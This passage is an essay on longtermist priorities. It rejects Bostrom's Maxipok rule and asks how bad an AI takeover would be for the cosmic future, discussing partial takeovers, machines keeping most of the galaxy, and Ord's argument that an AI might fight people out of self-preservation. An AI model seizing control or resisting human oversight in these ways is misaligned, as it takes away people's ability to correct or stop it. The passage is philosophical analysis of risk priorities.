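Forethought, the research organization where MacAskill works, later rejected the rule that longtermists should only reduce existential risk. Bostrom's version of this rule, "Maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarizes a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example of how following the rule could do harm. Suppose a world government could lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian rule and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. The future would be worth 99% of its full value on average without the government and 95% with it, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

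The rule makes sense if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons to think so. One is that any civilization able to survive might discover what is valuable and pursue it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Another is that the best use of a star might be so much better than every other use that a civilization would either find it or achieve almost nothing. They don't rule this out, but note that different groups could control different stars. If a tenth of the stars went to a group that used them in the best way, the future would have at least a tenth of its possible value.

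The same reasoning applies to a takeover, whose result could fall anywhere between a disaster and a success. Machines might keep most of the galaxy and leave people a small part, or only some of the machines might have good values. Forethought still lists preventing an all-out takeover among the traditional ways to reduce existential risk, and says its argument doesn't make such work less valuable in absolute terms. But someone who accepts the argument can't assume that a takeover would be as bad for the cosmic future as an asteroid.

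### What the three works need to add

Ord comes closest to making the missing claim. He argued that a machine would get a flawed copy of human values, and his Lego robot would certainly waste a galaxy. But his argument about reward and self-preservation explains only why a machine might fight us, not why its civilization would be empty or miserable. It is less certain that a language model would waste the galaxy, because such models have already learned a great deal about ethics, though it may not guide what they do.

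Karnofsky can call this the most important century whether humans or machines fill the galaxy. But to show that we should try to prevent a takeover for the sake of that future, he would have to say why a galaxy filled by machines would be worse. What We Owe the Future leaves that question open, so the cosmic stakes it describes don't show that a takeover would be worse than a future under human control. Both arguments need a claim about what the machines would value or experience before the vast future can support concern about takeover.

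Someone who accepts such a claim might also work on a problem that has little to do with saving lives. MacAskill said in the 2025 debate that almost nobody is interested in making a misaligned AI produce a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of takeover, and that humans would achieve 30% of the value of the best attainable future and the machines none. Improving the machines' values enough for them to achieve 10% would then gain 1% of that value, as much as cutting the chance of takeover by a third. But if a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its chance by a third would also save about 270 million people now alive, on average, while improving the machines' values would save none.
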